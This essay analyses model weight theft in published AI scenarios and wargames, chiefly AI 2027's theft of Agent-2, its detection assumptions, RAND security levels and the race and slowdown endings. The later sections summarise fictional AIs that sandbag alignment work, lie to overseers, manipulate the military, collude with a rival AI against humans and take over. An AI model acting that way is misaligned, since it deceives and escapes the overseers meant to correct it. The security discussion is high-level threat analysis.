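# Theft of Model Weights in Published AI Scenarios and Wargames

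## What weight theft is and what scenario exercises are

Weight theft means copying an AI developer's model weights without permission. The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who has them and enough chips can run the model and train it further. In several published scenarios and wargames about advanced AI, a state steals the leading developer's model. One is *AI 2027*, an April 2025 story about a race between a US and a Chinese developer.

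The leading developer may have to decide whether to race on or slow down, and its decision depends partly on how large it thinks its lead is. A theft changes the lead, but it changes the developer's estimate only if someone notices. A *detected theft* is one that the victim or its government learns of soon enough to act on. A *hidden theft* is one that the victim doesn't know about when it makes the decisions that depend on its lead. A theft discovered three years later still counts as hidden if the victim made those decisions in the meantime.

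### What the thief gets, and what it still lacks

Training is the expensive part of making a model. A developer runs enormous amounts of data through the model and adjusts the weights until the outputs are good. RAND (2024), a US research organisation, cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. It put the cost of running a model at under half a cent per thousand tokens (word fragments), or roughly 750 words. These models are old, but the gap between training and running costs explains why someone would steal a model. A thief avoids the training costs and pays only the running costs. The thief also needs the architecture, the layout that the weights fit into, but that is a far smaller secret, and the thief might be able to infer it from the weights.

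*Why Steal Model Weights?*, a short and admittedly hasty blog post by Banerjee, describes what a thief could do with stolen weights. The thief could remove the safeguards with some further training and use the model for surveillance or weapons work, sell copies to other states, or use a model the developer hasn't released yet to do AI research. The last use looks like the valuable one, because stealing a model that is already on sale gains the thief little if free alternatives are nearly as good, and they often are. Since January 2026, the best models with downloadable weights have trailed the best closed ones by about four months on average, according to Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress.

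Stealing model weights does not give the thief more chips, so it does not change the American lead in computing power. Since 2022, 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts the American advantage at nine to one, while Dan Wang puts it at roughly seven to one in Freedom Frequency's November 2026 essay *America and China*.

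The weights also give the thief little of the developer's know-how. Banerjee thinks they reveal the architecture and not much else about how the developer made the model, unless the developer trained it on internal documents that the thief can extract from it. He adds that anyone able to steal the weights has probably taken many of the developer's secrets as well. The developer keeps its staff and goes on to train the next version, which the thief must either match through its own research or steal. A second theft could be harder, because a developer that knows about the first will tighten its security. Banerjee suggests that an attacker might get only one chance, but partly retracts this because security is hard.

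Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) argues that compute is the biggest factor in who can compete at the frontier, and that cleverness probably can't make up for a tenfold shortage. The essay is about copying ideas and training on rivals' outputs, so it bears on weight theft only indirectly. But if it is right, a thief short of chips catches up on the day of the theft and then starts to fall behind again.

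### Secrets and distillation

Weight theft is one of several ways to gain from somebody else's model, and the exercises don't always distinguish between them. Another is to steal *algorithmic secrets*, the know-how about training and design. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) explains that stolen weights give the thief a capability it can use immediately, whereas stolen know-how helps it build later models. Its example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training method that made language models much more usable. A spy who had obtained it before publication would have had no model to run, but with enough compute, data and engineers could have improved every language model they trained from then on. Such know-how can also save a lot of compute. Between 2012 and 2023 better methods halved the compute needed for a given level of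 performance about every eight months. At that rate, a rival whose methods are a year out of date needs nearly three times the compute for the same result.

Secrets are also much smaller than weights. Dean (2025), in *Security Forecast*, a supplement to *AI 2027*, compares a leak of one kilobyte of crucial know-how a month with two terabytes for the weights. He puts the ratio at about a million, though his own figures give about two billion. An employee can memorize a kilobyte, and Dean assumes that about a thousand employees at a leading US company have fairly broad access to such material.

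*Distillation* means training a model on a stronger model's outputs, which a rival can collect by sending in questions like any other customer, without access to the weights. Epoch AI estimates, on evidence it admits is patchy, that this can cut the compute a follower needs several-fold, though probably not tenfold. A developer can prevent distillation, but not weight theft, by keeping its best model to itself. RAND lists distillation among its 38 ways of stealing weights because it counts mimicking a model as well as copying it. It's better to keep the two separate when tracking who has which model, since distillation leaves the rival with a different and usually weaker model.

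The methods differ in how visible they are to the developer. Distillation is the most visible because every question passes through the developer's own servers. Leaked secrets are probably the least visible, since an in-person conversation leaves no log. Weight theft falls in between. A security team can watch for terabytes leaving a data centre, and RAND expects the size of the files to make copying easier to monitor or prevent. But copying leaves the original in place, and SecurityWeek pointed out that a skilled intruder can enter, copy the weights and leave without altering anything, so the developer might never find out.

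RAND also states that most advanced intrusions persist for years before discovery. It cites a 2017 study of software flaws unknown to the vendor, which is probably better evidence about how long flaws stay secret than about how long intruders do. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public. Someone had noticed those attacks, since the experts knew of them, so a theft that never becomes public may still be known to the victim.

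A thief that offers the stolen model to the public also risks discovery, because the developer can check whether the model is its own, for instance by entering a trigger phrase it planted during training, as Banerjee suggests. Using the model in-house carries much less of this risk, and in-house research is also the most valuable use of an unreleased model.

### Leads, perceived leads and the multiplier

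A developer's *lead* is how far it is ahead of a rival, usually given in months. To measure the US lead over China, Epoch AI combines many benchmark results into one score per model, takes the best Chinese score on a given day, and counts back to the last day on which the leading US model did no better. From 2023 to the end of 2025, the lead averaged seven months and ranged from four to fourteen. It was widest in May 2024, when a Chinese model first overtook GPT-4. Wang's more recent figure in Freedom Frequency is six to nine months.

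Epoch's measure covers models that outsiders can test, so it can miss those that developers keep in-house. There is also a more basic disagreement about whether to measure the lead in months at all. Parrack argues that the real American edge over China is its compute, not a few months of research. A theft looks less damaging by that measure, because it could erase a lead of months overnight but wouldn't change how many chips each country has.

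The *perceived lead* is the lead the front developer believes it has. Suppose a developer is six months ahead, and a rival secretly copies its best model on the first of March. The developer still believes it is six months ahead, but the gap between their best models is close to zero once the rival gets its copy running. If the developer then pauses for four months to work on safety, it expects to still be two months ahead. Instead it will be behind, by up to four months if the rival can match the developer's earlier pace, and by less if a shortage of chips slows the rival down.

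The effect is larger once AI does much of the research. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) defines the *research progress multiplier* as how many times faster algorithmic progress goes with AI help than without it. At a multiplier of 5, a leader gets through twenty weeks' worth of work in four weeks, while a rival with no AI help gets through four. The gap therefore grows by sixteen weeks' worth of work every four weeks. If the rival steals the model and can use it equally well, both progress at the same rate and the gap stops growing.

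A thief could use the model equally well only if it had enough chips to run the AI researchers. Kokotajlo and Lifland assign a multiplier of 5 to a model whose developer can run thirty AI agents per human researcher on 5% of its compute. A thief with a ninth of the developer's compute would have to use 45% of its own to run the same number of agents, leaving much less for experiments. Its multiplier would presumably be between 1 and 5.

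The multiplier is a measure forecasters devised, and it leaves out gains from larger training runs. Kokotajlo and Lifland put it at 5, 25, 250 and 2,000 for four successive milestones, the last of which is superintelligence. In December 2025 they added a note that the forecast relies substantially on intuitive judgment. Such numbers are best read as assumptions in a scenario.

### Security levels

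Exercises and policy papers often describe a developer's defences using a five-level scale that RAND introduced in 2024. Each level, from SL1 to SL5, is defined by the strongest kind of attacker that a system should be able to stop. The table condenses the definitions that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reprint.

| Level | Attacker the system should stop | Rough size of one operation |
|---|---|---|
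| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million; insiders have less money but better access |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the strongest states | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

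RAND's definitions say that a system at the lower levels can "likely" stop its attacker, but for SL5 they require only a plausible claim that it can. In 2024, RAND judged SL5 "currently not possible". Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues published a first version of a standard for the level, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, in May 2026. A developer can also protect different assets at different levels, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of a company that protects its weights at level 4 and its secrets at level 2.

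The scale rates security by whether an attack fails. Many of the measures behind it, such as logging and anomaly detection, would help a victim notice a break-in, but no level specifies how soon a victim should learn of a successful theft. An exercise can therefore place a developer at SL3 without specifying whether or when it would detect a theft.

### Written scenarios and wargames

A *written scenario* is a narrative of a possible future in which the writers decide every event. In a *wargame*, or tabletop exercise, people play the actors, and a facilitator or a set of rules decides what their moves achieve. Both have a long history outside AI. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) traces scenario analysis to Herman Kahn at RAND in the 1960s and notes that Shell used it to get through the 1973 oil crisis. Militaries have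 long used wargames to train officers, and by the 1960s researchers were using them to think about nuclear catastrophe.

A good scenario shows that a chain of events is coherent. The author has to specify how many chips each actor has in a given month and why each actor acts as it does, so a reader who disagrees can point to the step that fails. But the author controls both the thief and the victim, so the victim discovers the theft if the story needs it. Authors may even favor discovery, since a theft that nobody notices gives the characters nothing to react to.

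Wargames take some of that control away. The person playing China pursues their own goals and may well do something the designer never thought of. A game is therefore evidence about what people do under its rules. In *Intelligence Rising*, which Gruetzemacher and colleagues ran 43 times, theft of weights or secrets was among the most common events. Hidden theft is awkward to play, however, because the thief has to tell the facilitator about it privately, and the victims may be sitting at the same table and notice.

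Neither kind of exercise yields a probability. Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe scenarios as covering futures that are plausible but not necessarily likely. A plausible story can be quite unlikely, since one with ten steps, each 80% likely given the ones before, comes true about one time in nine. In games, if the rules let espionage succeed on a roll of three or higher, the success rate over many games mostly reflects that rule.

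Four questions make it possible to compare one exercise with another:

1. **What does the thief take, and when?** It could be weights or secrets, from a model on sale or one still in-house. A theft before AI speeds up research much is worth less than the same theft a year later.
2. **Who finds out, and how soon?** The developer may know while its government doesn't, or the other way round. A month's delay means little at a multiplier of 1 and a great deal at 25.
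3. **What does the victim do next?** It might lock down its data centres, retaliate, speed up, or carry on as before because it has no idea.
4. **What happens to the lead?** This has two answers, one for the true lead and one for the perceived lead. After a detected theft the victim can revise its estimate, though it may still misjudge how well the thief can use the model. After a hidden theft it goes on planning with the old number.

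## How AI 2027 tells the theft of Agent-2, and what it assumes about detection

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* follows OpenBrain, a fictional company that leads American AI development, and its Chinese rival DeepCent from mid-2025 onwards. In February 2027, Chinese intelligence copies Agent-2, OpenBrain's best model. OpenBrain detects the theft almost immediately and tells the White House. Much of the plot depends on this detection, which is also a major reason China steals only one model.

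The AI Futures Project is a small group that forecasts AI progress. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, led the writing, and Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen also worked on it full time. The blogger Scott Alexander rewrote their drafts to make them more engaging. Romeo Dean, then a student at Harvard, wrote the security supplement part-time and helped with the security parts of the story, as Lifland recalls in *50* (2026), an episode of the AI safety research podcast AXRP.

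Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) say they wrote *AI 2027* by starting from the present and asking what would happen next, one period at a time, until they reached an ending. They then scrapped the draft and started again, many times. They also drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people.

AI 2027 warns that its guesses get much less certain after 2026, and the theft happens soon after that. Lifland explains on AXRP that he and his co-authors tried to get the big things right, such as how far the government gets involved, and then filled in details they knew were individually unlikely. They also didn't want to pick the most likely outcome every month, because a dramatic event with a 3% chance each month would then never happen in the story, even though it is slightly more likely than not to happen within two years. A Chinese theft at some point in the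 race seems to be one of the big things, while the early-morning alarm seems more like a detail, even though a great deal depends on it.

### One chance to steal

By early 2026 in the story, OpenBrain uses a model called Agent-1 for its own research and makes algorithmic progress 50% faster than it would without AI. The model is worth stealing because it could speed up China's research by nearly as much. OpenBrain's security is then at SL2. It reaches SL3 by the middle of the year, which still isn't meant to stop a leading state agency.

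China has about 12% of the world's AI compute at this point, and DeepCent is about six months behind OpenBrain. The Chinese leadership commits to a national AI effort, in which companies pool their research and most new chips go to a single guarded site beside a nuclear power plant. The intelligence agencies step up their plans to steal OpenBrain's weights. Their hackers think they can steal them with help from spies inside the company, "but perhaps only once", because OpenBrain will notice, tighten its security and possibly shut them out for good. The leadership must therefore choose between stealing Agent-1 now and waiting for a better model, at the risk that OpenBrain improves its security first.

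This is a dilemma only because the Chinese planners expect OpenBrain to notice a theft. If they thought they could copy the weights undetected, they could take Agent-1 in 2026 and Agent-2 in 2027. With a multiplier of 1.5, having Agent-1 for the seven months from July to February would have given DeepCent three and a half extra months of algorithmic progress, minus whatever it lost to its shortage of chips. China gives that up to save its one attempt for a better model. By January 2027, the latest version of Agent-1 can double OpenBrain's pace, and Agent-2 can triple it.

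### The theft and the response

OpenBrain keeps Agent-2 in-house. About 200 of its researchers and 50 government officials know what the model can do, and China knows too, through several spies in the project. Kokotajlo and colleagues imagine that many of the spies are coerced, for instance through relatives in China. In February OpenBrain shows the model to the National Security Council, the Defense Department and the government's AI Safety Institute. The officials are most interested in its hacking, which is only a little worse than that of the best humans and which thousands of copies can do at once. The President decides against nationalising the company and adds security requirements to its defence contract, but they come too late to prevent the theft.

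Chinese leaders order the theft. An insider with legitimate access, who may be willing, coerced or unaware, helps the attackers copy Agent-2, and the active part of the operation takes less than two hours. In an explanatory box, the AI Futures Project describes it as a smash and grab, fast but not covert. Early one morning, a copy of Agent-1 that monitors network traffic flags an unusual transfer and alerts the company's leaders, who tell the White House. Nobody spends time working out who did it, because the signs of a state operation are unmistakable. Russia also wants the model but fails to get it because it waited too long to get its people into the right places.

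The White House adds military and intelligence personnel to OpenBrain's security team, and their first job is to prevent another theft. They close most of the data centres' outside connections, but the sites that train the model need to exchange weights quickly, so the links between them stay open with closer monitoring and an extra layer of encryption.

The President also authorises cyberattacks on DeepCent. By then 40% of China's AI compute is at the guarded site, which China has cut off from outside networks, and the attacks do no serious immediate damage. Both countries move military forces around Taiwan. DeepCent has to get Agent-2 running with about half of OpenBrain's computing power, spread over more chips, which are generally worse and of several makes. DeepCent gives much of this work to Agent-2 itself, and within about a month is using its hardware almost as efficiently as the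 Americans use theirs.

### What the story assumes about detection

The scenario and its security supplement contain four separate assumptions about who notices a theft and when.

| Assumption | Where it stands | When the US side learns |
|---|---|---|
| The thief expects OpenBrain to notice | Story, mid-2026 | In time to block a second theft |
| A monitoring agent flags the transfer | Story, February 2027 | During the theft or very soon after |
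| The US government finds out | Security supplement | Within a month |
| US intelligence would see a second attempt coming | Footnote 62, May 2027 | Before the theft |

The explanatory box in AI 2027 and the story don't fully agree. According to the box, the attackers either fool the live monitoring or switch it off, but in the story a monitor, a copy of Agent-1, catches the transfer. If the monitoring was off, it is unclear how the copy detected anything.

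The two would be compatible if the attackers needed to stay hidden for only two hours. They would disable whatever could have stopped the copying while it was under way, and a second system, or the same one once restored, would find the traces later that morning. That would fit both the "smash and grab" label and the thief's own expectations. A spy agency that is sure of being caught has no reason to spend months covering its tracks, so it will work as fast as it can, even though the victim is likely to notice a fast theft.

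But this reading assumes that the traces survive and that somebody looks at them, and AI 2027 gives no reason to expect either. An attacker who can defeat the live monitoring has at least some chance of defeating later detection too. Changing one sentence of the story could make the alarm come three weeks later, or never, without requiring any change to the explanatory box.

The security supplement allows for later detection than the story depicts. Dean expects the US government to find out "within a month" of the theft, which fits an alarm on the same morning but also one four weeks later, and that delay would change the story considerably. If the theft happened on the first of February and OpenBrain learned of it on the first of March, the company would have done three months' worth of algorithmic work in between, at a multiplier of 3, and would be about to have Agent-3, which arrives in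 March. The fast connections used to take Agent-2 and whatever routes the spies used would still be open, so China could try to steal the new model before anyone closed them.

Dean gives no reason for the figure where he states it, although he argues for many of his other estimates and polled security professionals on some of them. The figure matters to his timeline because the discovery is one reason the government gets involved. He splits RAND's security levels into one scale for weights and another for secrets. A developer reaches a given level for weights if it has a 95% chance of stopping the matching class of attacker from stealing its best model within two months. Leading US companies stay at level 2 until 2026 and then reach level 3. OpenBrain moves to level 4 after the theft and, with the government's help, reaches level 5 about a year after it reached level 3.

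Dean's second reason for the government to step in is that AI is becoming more valuable, so an undetected theft wouldn't necessarily leave OpenBrain at level 3 for good. But it would remove the most urgent reason for change, in a year when the best model is out of date within months.

The boldest of the four assumptions is in footnote 62, which explains why officials in May 2027 are satisfied that the weights are safe for now. Agent-3 is a file of about ten terabytes, and OpenBrain has closed enough high-bandwidth connections that a theft like the first would take more than three months. Kokotajlo and colleagues admit that this alone wouldn't guarantee safety against a top-priority operation with a billion dollars and a thousand experts, which China could mount. For that case they rely on inspections of the data centres and an American espionage network on high alert, and the intelligence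 agencies are confident that they would at least know beforehand if China were preparing such a theft.

The agencies' confidence belongs to characters in a story, and no second theft attempt occurs to test it. The story mentions no warning before the February theft. In May, when the agencies are this confident, one spy at OpenBrain is still passing algorithmic secrets to Beijing, and they don't catch that person until August, by wiretapping the company's employees. But a thousand people preparing for months are much harder to hide than one informant, and the agencies have known what to look for since February. Advance warning seems plausible for a very large operation, and less plausible for a smaller one that relies on an insider, like the one that succeeded in February.

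The surviving spy also shows that *AI 2027* includes hidden theft, though not of weights. The explanatory box assumes that China has been stealing algorithmic secrets for years, and occasionally code, because they are easier to get than weights and their theft is much harder to detect. Dean estimates that about 2,000 employees of leading US companies will have access to the most important secrets through 2026, and that about 1% of them, or 20 people, will be leaking to the other side at the peak. He starts from a rate of 0.5%, roughly that of spies among the thousand most important people on the Manhattan Project. *AI 2027* therefore assumes that a victim can miss theft for years when the amount of data stolen is small. It treats weights differently because the files are large, so file size is important to its argument.

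### Why China steals only one model

After February, OpenBrain builds Agent-3 and Agent-4, and China gets neither. In August the Chinese leadership discusses a second theft. Doves suggest trying harder, perhaps by physically infiltrating a data centre, while hawks would rather act against Taiwan, which still makes most of America's AI chips. In the end DeepCent has to train its own models.

One reason is the limit on uploads. To get ten terabytes out over three months, a thief would have to average about 1.3 megabytes a second. The first theft moved a file of roughly three terabytes in under two hours, at more than 300 times that rate. A thief can therefore no longer take the weights quickly, which gives the defenders three months to notice the theft and cut it off.

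Romeo Dean explained the reasoning in an online discussion, after a reader objected that it was naive to think China could steal the weights only once or twice. He agreed that a theft of Agent-3 or Agent-4 was very plausible and called the decision a "toss up" at the time of writing. He recalled two deciding considerations. OpenBrain and the national security agencies could quickly and cheaply make another theft harder and, above all, slower to prepare. China also had less to gain, because it was only two or three months behind through 2027.

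These reasons reinforce each other. If DeepCent is two months behind and the copying takes three, DeepCent will match the stolen model by its own work a month before the copy arrives, provided it keeps pace. It may not, because by August its multiplier is 10 against OpenBrain's 25, and the AI Futures Project expects the gap to grow. A longer lead would make even a slow second theft more valuable.

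Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who commented on the scenario before its release, came to think in the same discussion that a second theft was more likely than not. He guessed that China would have stolen at least the results of Agent-3's or Agent-4's later training, the stage that turns a general text predictor into a capable agent, and probably the full weights. He had become less optimistic about upload limits because developers seemed to be moving towards smaller models with more of this later training, and because he now expected that a thief could compress a model further than he had thought, for instance by distillation.

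An upload limit delays the theft of a model in proportion to the model's size. If a thief could fit what mattered about Agent-3 into two terabytes instead of ten, the upload would take 18 days instead of three months. That is well within a two-month lead, so the stolen model would still be worth having when it arrived.

Greenblatt still thought a single theft was plausible, though less likely. There are only three main models to steal before December 2027, when OpenBrain's security becomes very good, so two thefts would already take most of them. AI progress in the story is also so fast that there is time for only a few operations that each take a month or more. His doubts were about the upload limits. He listed the difficulty of running a huge operation undetected as the other reason the later models stay safe, and he didn't retract it. But a smaller file needs a smaller operation, or at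 least a shorter one, so his argument probably weakens the assumption about detection too.

Dean's first consideration also depends on the alarm. OpenBrain closes its connections because it knows somebody used them. If the theft of Agent-2 had gone undetected, OpenBrain would still have had the same connections and the same compromised insider in March, and China would have had no reason to think it had used up its only chance. The lag of two or three months would still reduce the gain from another theft, but the cost and preparation time would be about the same as in February. So by the story's logic, a second theft is much more likely if the first goes undetected.

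### What reviewers and the authors have said since

Max Harms of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute reviewed the scenario within a week of its publication, in *Thoughts on AI 2027*. He doubts that the theft would happen by February 2027. He thinks China's leaders like to follow fast, don't mind being a little behind for now, and are happy to have spies collect algorithmic improvements, but are less keen on "burning intelligence operatives" for one model. He also thinks that anyone who wanted a model like Agent-1 could get one free from Meta or another company a few months later.

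Harms's point about burning operatives assumes that a theft would expose them. The Chinese planners in the story assume the same but draw the opposite conclusion. If the spies could copy the weights and stay in place, Harms's main reason for doubt would be much weaker. He also expects security to be worse than in the scenario, with several spies still in every major Western developer in May 2027, which would presumably make a theft easier to hide.

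Harms adds that the point doesn't matter much to the overall story, because American intelligence might see China nationalising its AI companies and the government would react in a similar way. Nationalisation could cause the same alarm as the theft, but without the stolen model DeepCent would have to reach the level of Agent-2 by its own work. Harms can discount this because he expects China to do well anyway, and perhaps even to be ahead by August 2027 thanks to better algorithms. Readers who rate China's chances lower have reason to give the theft more weight.

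Lifland still tells the theft the same way. In August 2026 he said on AXRP that it makes the arms race stronger, because China had been well behind before. He would change the single American leader, since he now thinks a close race among several US companies is more likely, and he says that he and his co-authors could have foreseen it. By the time they noticed the companies drawing closer together, the change would have required revisions throughout the scenario, so they left it. A close race would make theft easier, because a thief could target the least secure of several companies with nearly equal models. If one company detected the theft, connections at the others would also stay open unless they heard about it and acted.

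The forecasts behind *AI 2027* have changed more than once. FutureSearch, a forecasting company that worked on the original timelines, notes that the dates drifted later during 2025, and that Kokotajlo and Lifland moved theirs earlier again in early 2026. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moves Kokotajlo's median from late 2029 to mid-2028 for an AI so good at coding that a company would sooner lay off all its programmers than give it up.

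In August 2026, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) found that events were moving at roughly 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace. They judged the mid-2026 chapter, in which China considers the theft, less accurate than the previous one. As far as they could tell, China had not merged its AI projects or prioritized compute as the scenario describes. They thought the six-month gap between the United States and China was about right, though it was four months by one measure, and 12% still seemed a reasonable estimate of China's share of compute.

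They also decided that Anthropic and OpenAI didn't deserve the SL3 rating that OpenBrain has by then, because neither company was yet secure against its own AI agents. They thought the weights alone might be safer, since China has less reason to risk its spies on a single model without a national push. But if the companies are less secure than OpenBrain, a theft would be easier than in the story, and a company that can't control its own agents may be slow to spot an intruder. The August grading doesn't revisit the alarm, the month in the security supplement or the advance warning in footnote 62.

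AI 2027 sets the theft in February 2027, which is two months away as of December 2026. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead expect that if progress continues at three quarters of the scenario's pace, AI will automate coding in mid-2027, a few months later than in the story. A theft at the same level of capability would also come a few months later.

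## What the theft does to the race and slowdown endings of AI 2027

DeepCent gets limited benefit from the February theft because it needs about a month to get Agent-2 running well, and by then OpenBrain has Agent-3. But the theft helps keep China close to OpenBrain, which matters in autumn 2027, when OpenBrain's safety researchers find signs that the newest model, Agent-4, is working against the company. When they ask for a pause, their opponents answer that the evidence is weak and, above all, that DeepCent is only two months behind.

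The table shows the gap from before the theft through both endings. The multipliers are estimates by the AI Futures Project, which calls the later ones highly uncertain. A dash marks a figure missing from the story.

| Date | DeepCent's lag | OpenBrain's multiplier | DeepCent's multiplier | Compute, OpenBrain v DeepCent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2026 | About six months | 1.5 | – | – |
| February 2027 (theft) | – | 3 | – | 2 to 1 |
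| August 2027 | Two months | 25 | 10 | 20% v 10% of world total |
| October 2027 (vote) | Two months | 50 to 70 | – | – |
| Race, November 2027 | Three months | 250 | – | – |
| Slowdown, November 2027 | Shrinking | 20 | – | 50% v 10% of world total |
| Slowdown, December 2027 | None | – | – | 5 to 1 |
| Slowdown, February 2028 | Small | 200 | 150 | 5 to 1 |

### What two months means

Two ways of calculating how far DeepCent is behind OpenBrain in August give nearly the same answer. OpenBrain's multiplier was 10 in June and DeepCent's is 10 in August, which puts DeepCent two months behind. The other calculation uses the pace of research. With plausible values for the months the story skips, OpenBrain does about 47 months' worth of ordinary algorithmic research from February through July. DeepCent works at half OpenBrain's pace in August, mainly because it has too few chips. If it had worked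 at half OpenBrain's pace since the theft, it would have done about 23 months' worth, a total OpenBrain passed in early June.

OpenBrain's lead shrinks from six months to two, but the amount of research it represents grows about eightfold because OpenBrain gets much more done each month. In mid-2026, at a multiplier of 1.5, six months of its work equals nine months of ordinary research. By October 2027, its last two months of work equal about 75 months of ordinary research, or more than six years.

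OpenBrain's lead in amount of research matters for what each side's AI can do today, such as hacking the other side. Its lead in calendar time is a better measure of how long it could pause, because DeepCent's AIs are speeding up too. If OpenBrain stopped, DeepCent would catch up in roughly two months, or longer if its chip shortage slowed it down.

### The theft, the chips and the spies

The stolen weights are only one reason DeepCent stays this close. China has also put almost all its compute behind DeepCent, which probably matters most, and its spies pass on algorithmic secrets.

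The AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins*, a reply to critics of the scenario, estimates that in 2024 the US had about 75% of the world's advanced AI chips and China about 15%. But both countries spread their chips over many companies. Google had about 15% of the world total, OpenAI 5% to 10%, and the Chinese developer DeepSeek barely 1%. In the story, China gathers 10% of the world's chips into a single project while the leading American company has 15% to 20%, so the fivefold US advantage shrinks to at most twofold between the leading projects.

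Suppose China had stolen the model but left its chips scattered. OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of Agent-3 on 6% of its compute. A rival with half of OpenBrain's compute would need 12% of its own to run as many, and one with a twentieth, about DeepSeek's position, would need 120%. Agent-2 may well need less compute per copy, but the ratios would be the same.

The effect of the stolen secrets is harder to separate from that of the stolen weights. Before the Americans catch the last spy in August, China learns the design of Agent-3 and the plans for Agent-4, which it could not have got from the Agent-2 weights. In the race ending, DeepCent's lag grows to three months by November. Losing the spy may be part of the reason, but OpenBrain's much faster AIs could also explain it.

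AI 2027 doesn't state how much the theft alone narrowed the gap, so any figure is an inference. The estimates here assume that DeepCent was still six months behind in February 2027. If it had kept up half of OpenBrain's pace without Agent-2, it would have been about three months behind in August. That estimate is generous to DeepCent, since some of its pace came from Agent-2. If DeepCent had instead followed OpenBrain's path at a constant delay, it would still have been six months behind, and its chip shortage could have made the delay longer. The theft therefore probably reduced the August gap by at least one month, and perhaps by four or more.

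The AI Futures Project describes China's lag in the scenario as three to six months through 2028. That is longer than the story's two-month lag in August, and closer to the lag this calculation gives for a story without the theft.

### The argument against pausing Agent-4

The evidence against Agent-4 is circumstantial. Its work on some alignment tasks (getting an AI to have the goals its developer intends) improves when researchers add random noise to the model, as if it had been doing them badly on purpose. Tools that read its internal activity also suggest it thinks about deception and AI takeover more than its work requires. In September the safety team proposes shelving Agent-4 and having the older Agent-3 design a more transparent replacement, even if it is less capable.

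The company's leaders are interested, but they have no proof, and DeepCent is "just two months behind". If only OpenBrain paused, China could gain the lead and, they fear, control over the future. That fear matters as much as the two-month gap. A company that expected to share the market with a rival could accept falling a month behind, but OpenBrain's leaders think whoever reaches superintelligence first may decide everything afterwards.

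In October a whistleblower gives the safety team's memo to the *New York Times*, and the public is furious. The White House responds by setting up an Oversight Committee of government officials and OpenBrain leaders to manage the company. The worried researchers ask the committee to stop all internal use of Agent-4, because the whole project depends on a system that may be trying to take over.

Their opponents repeat that the evidence is inconclusive and that DeepCent is two months behind. They see two ways to slow down and keep the lead: sabotaging the Chinese project, probably with physical strikes, or negotiating a last-minute treaty. Both look extreme and unlikely. The chief executive, who only pretends to be neutral, suggests some extra safety training and monitoring so that work can continue at almost full speed.

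Besides China, the OpenBrain and defence officials who make the decision have another reason to continue. According to the summary of AI 2027, they stand to lose a lot of power by slowing down.

The committee votes 6–4 in both endings. In the race ending, the six want to keep using Agent-4, and in the slowdown ending, the six want to slow down and reassess, so two members changing sides is enough to change the outcome. Public pressure and their own fear of misalignment move the majority to slow down. DeepCent is two months behind in both endings, so the small lead is an argument for racing in both and can't explain why they diverge.

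The AI Futures Project wrote the race ending first, as the most plausible continuation. It then returned to the same point and looked for the most likely path that would keep humans in control. It doesn't recommend the slowdown ending as a plan, though it thinks slowing down is the better choice.

### The race ending

After the vote, OpenBrain makes quick fixes that remove the warning signs but not the underlying problem. Agent-4 designs a successor, Agent-5, whose only goal is to make the world safe for Agent-4. By November, DeepCent is three months behind OpenBrain, with a multiplier of about 25 compared with OpenBrain's 250.

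China now badly wants a treaty. The General Secretary understands that the US could soon use AI to bring down his government, and Chinese safety researchers have frightened him with their own case that the AIs are misaligned. He offers large concessions in exchange for a mutual pause, and most Americans favour talks. But OpenBrain's leaders ask the President, "Why stop when we are winning?", and he agrees with them.

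US leaders decide against a pause in October because their two-month lead is too small to risk, then against a treaty in November because their three-month lead is too valuable to give up. But a treaty that China kept would also stop DeepCent, so the US would keep its lead. Since the leaders treat both leads as reasons to continue, they might not have been more careful with a lead of six months.

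In 2028 Agent-5 also exploits the threat from China, persuading the US military that China is using its AI to build terrifying weapons. The Chinese AIs make the same argument about the US in Beijing, and both countries hand more of their armed forces over to AI. China's best model, DeepCent-2, has recognised what Agent-5 is doing because it would do the same. The two AIs' goals differ somewhat, but they agree to support each other against the humans.

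In 2029 the two governments make peace and replace both AIs with Consensus-1, which the two AIs design together. It is supposed to help both countries flourish, but it serves the AIs that designed it, and in mid-2030 it kills humanity.

The bargain requires a second superhuman AI, and the theft helps China get one in time. But humans would probably have been doomed without the bargain. AI 2027 gives December 2027 as the last month in which humans had a plausible chance of keeping control, and the two AIs reach their agreement after that. If China had been further behind, Agent-5 would have had one fewer rival.

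### The slowdown ending

After a majority votes to slow down, OpenBrain keeps Agent-4 running at first but cuts its copies off from their shared memory, so they have to message each other in English. It also brings in several dozen outside researchers. The researchers question isolated copies and catch them telling contradictory lies, which is enough to get Agent-4 shut down.

OpenBrain then spends October training Safer-1, a model that reasons in English its overseers can read. Safer-1 is still misaligned, but it can't plot without somebody noticing. It is also much weaker than Agent-4, the model OpenBrain had in September, with a multiplier of 20 compared with 70. DeepCent keeps developing its own AI during this time.

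In November the President tries to protect the lead using a plan the White House drew up in August. He uses the Defense Production Act, a law that gives him powers over private industry, to close the advanced AI projects of the five next-largest American developers and sell most of their compute to OpenBrain. The developers' leaders cooperate in return for places in the merged project. OpenBrain's share of world compute rises from 20% to 50%, while DeepCent has 10%.

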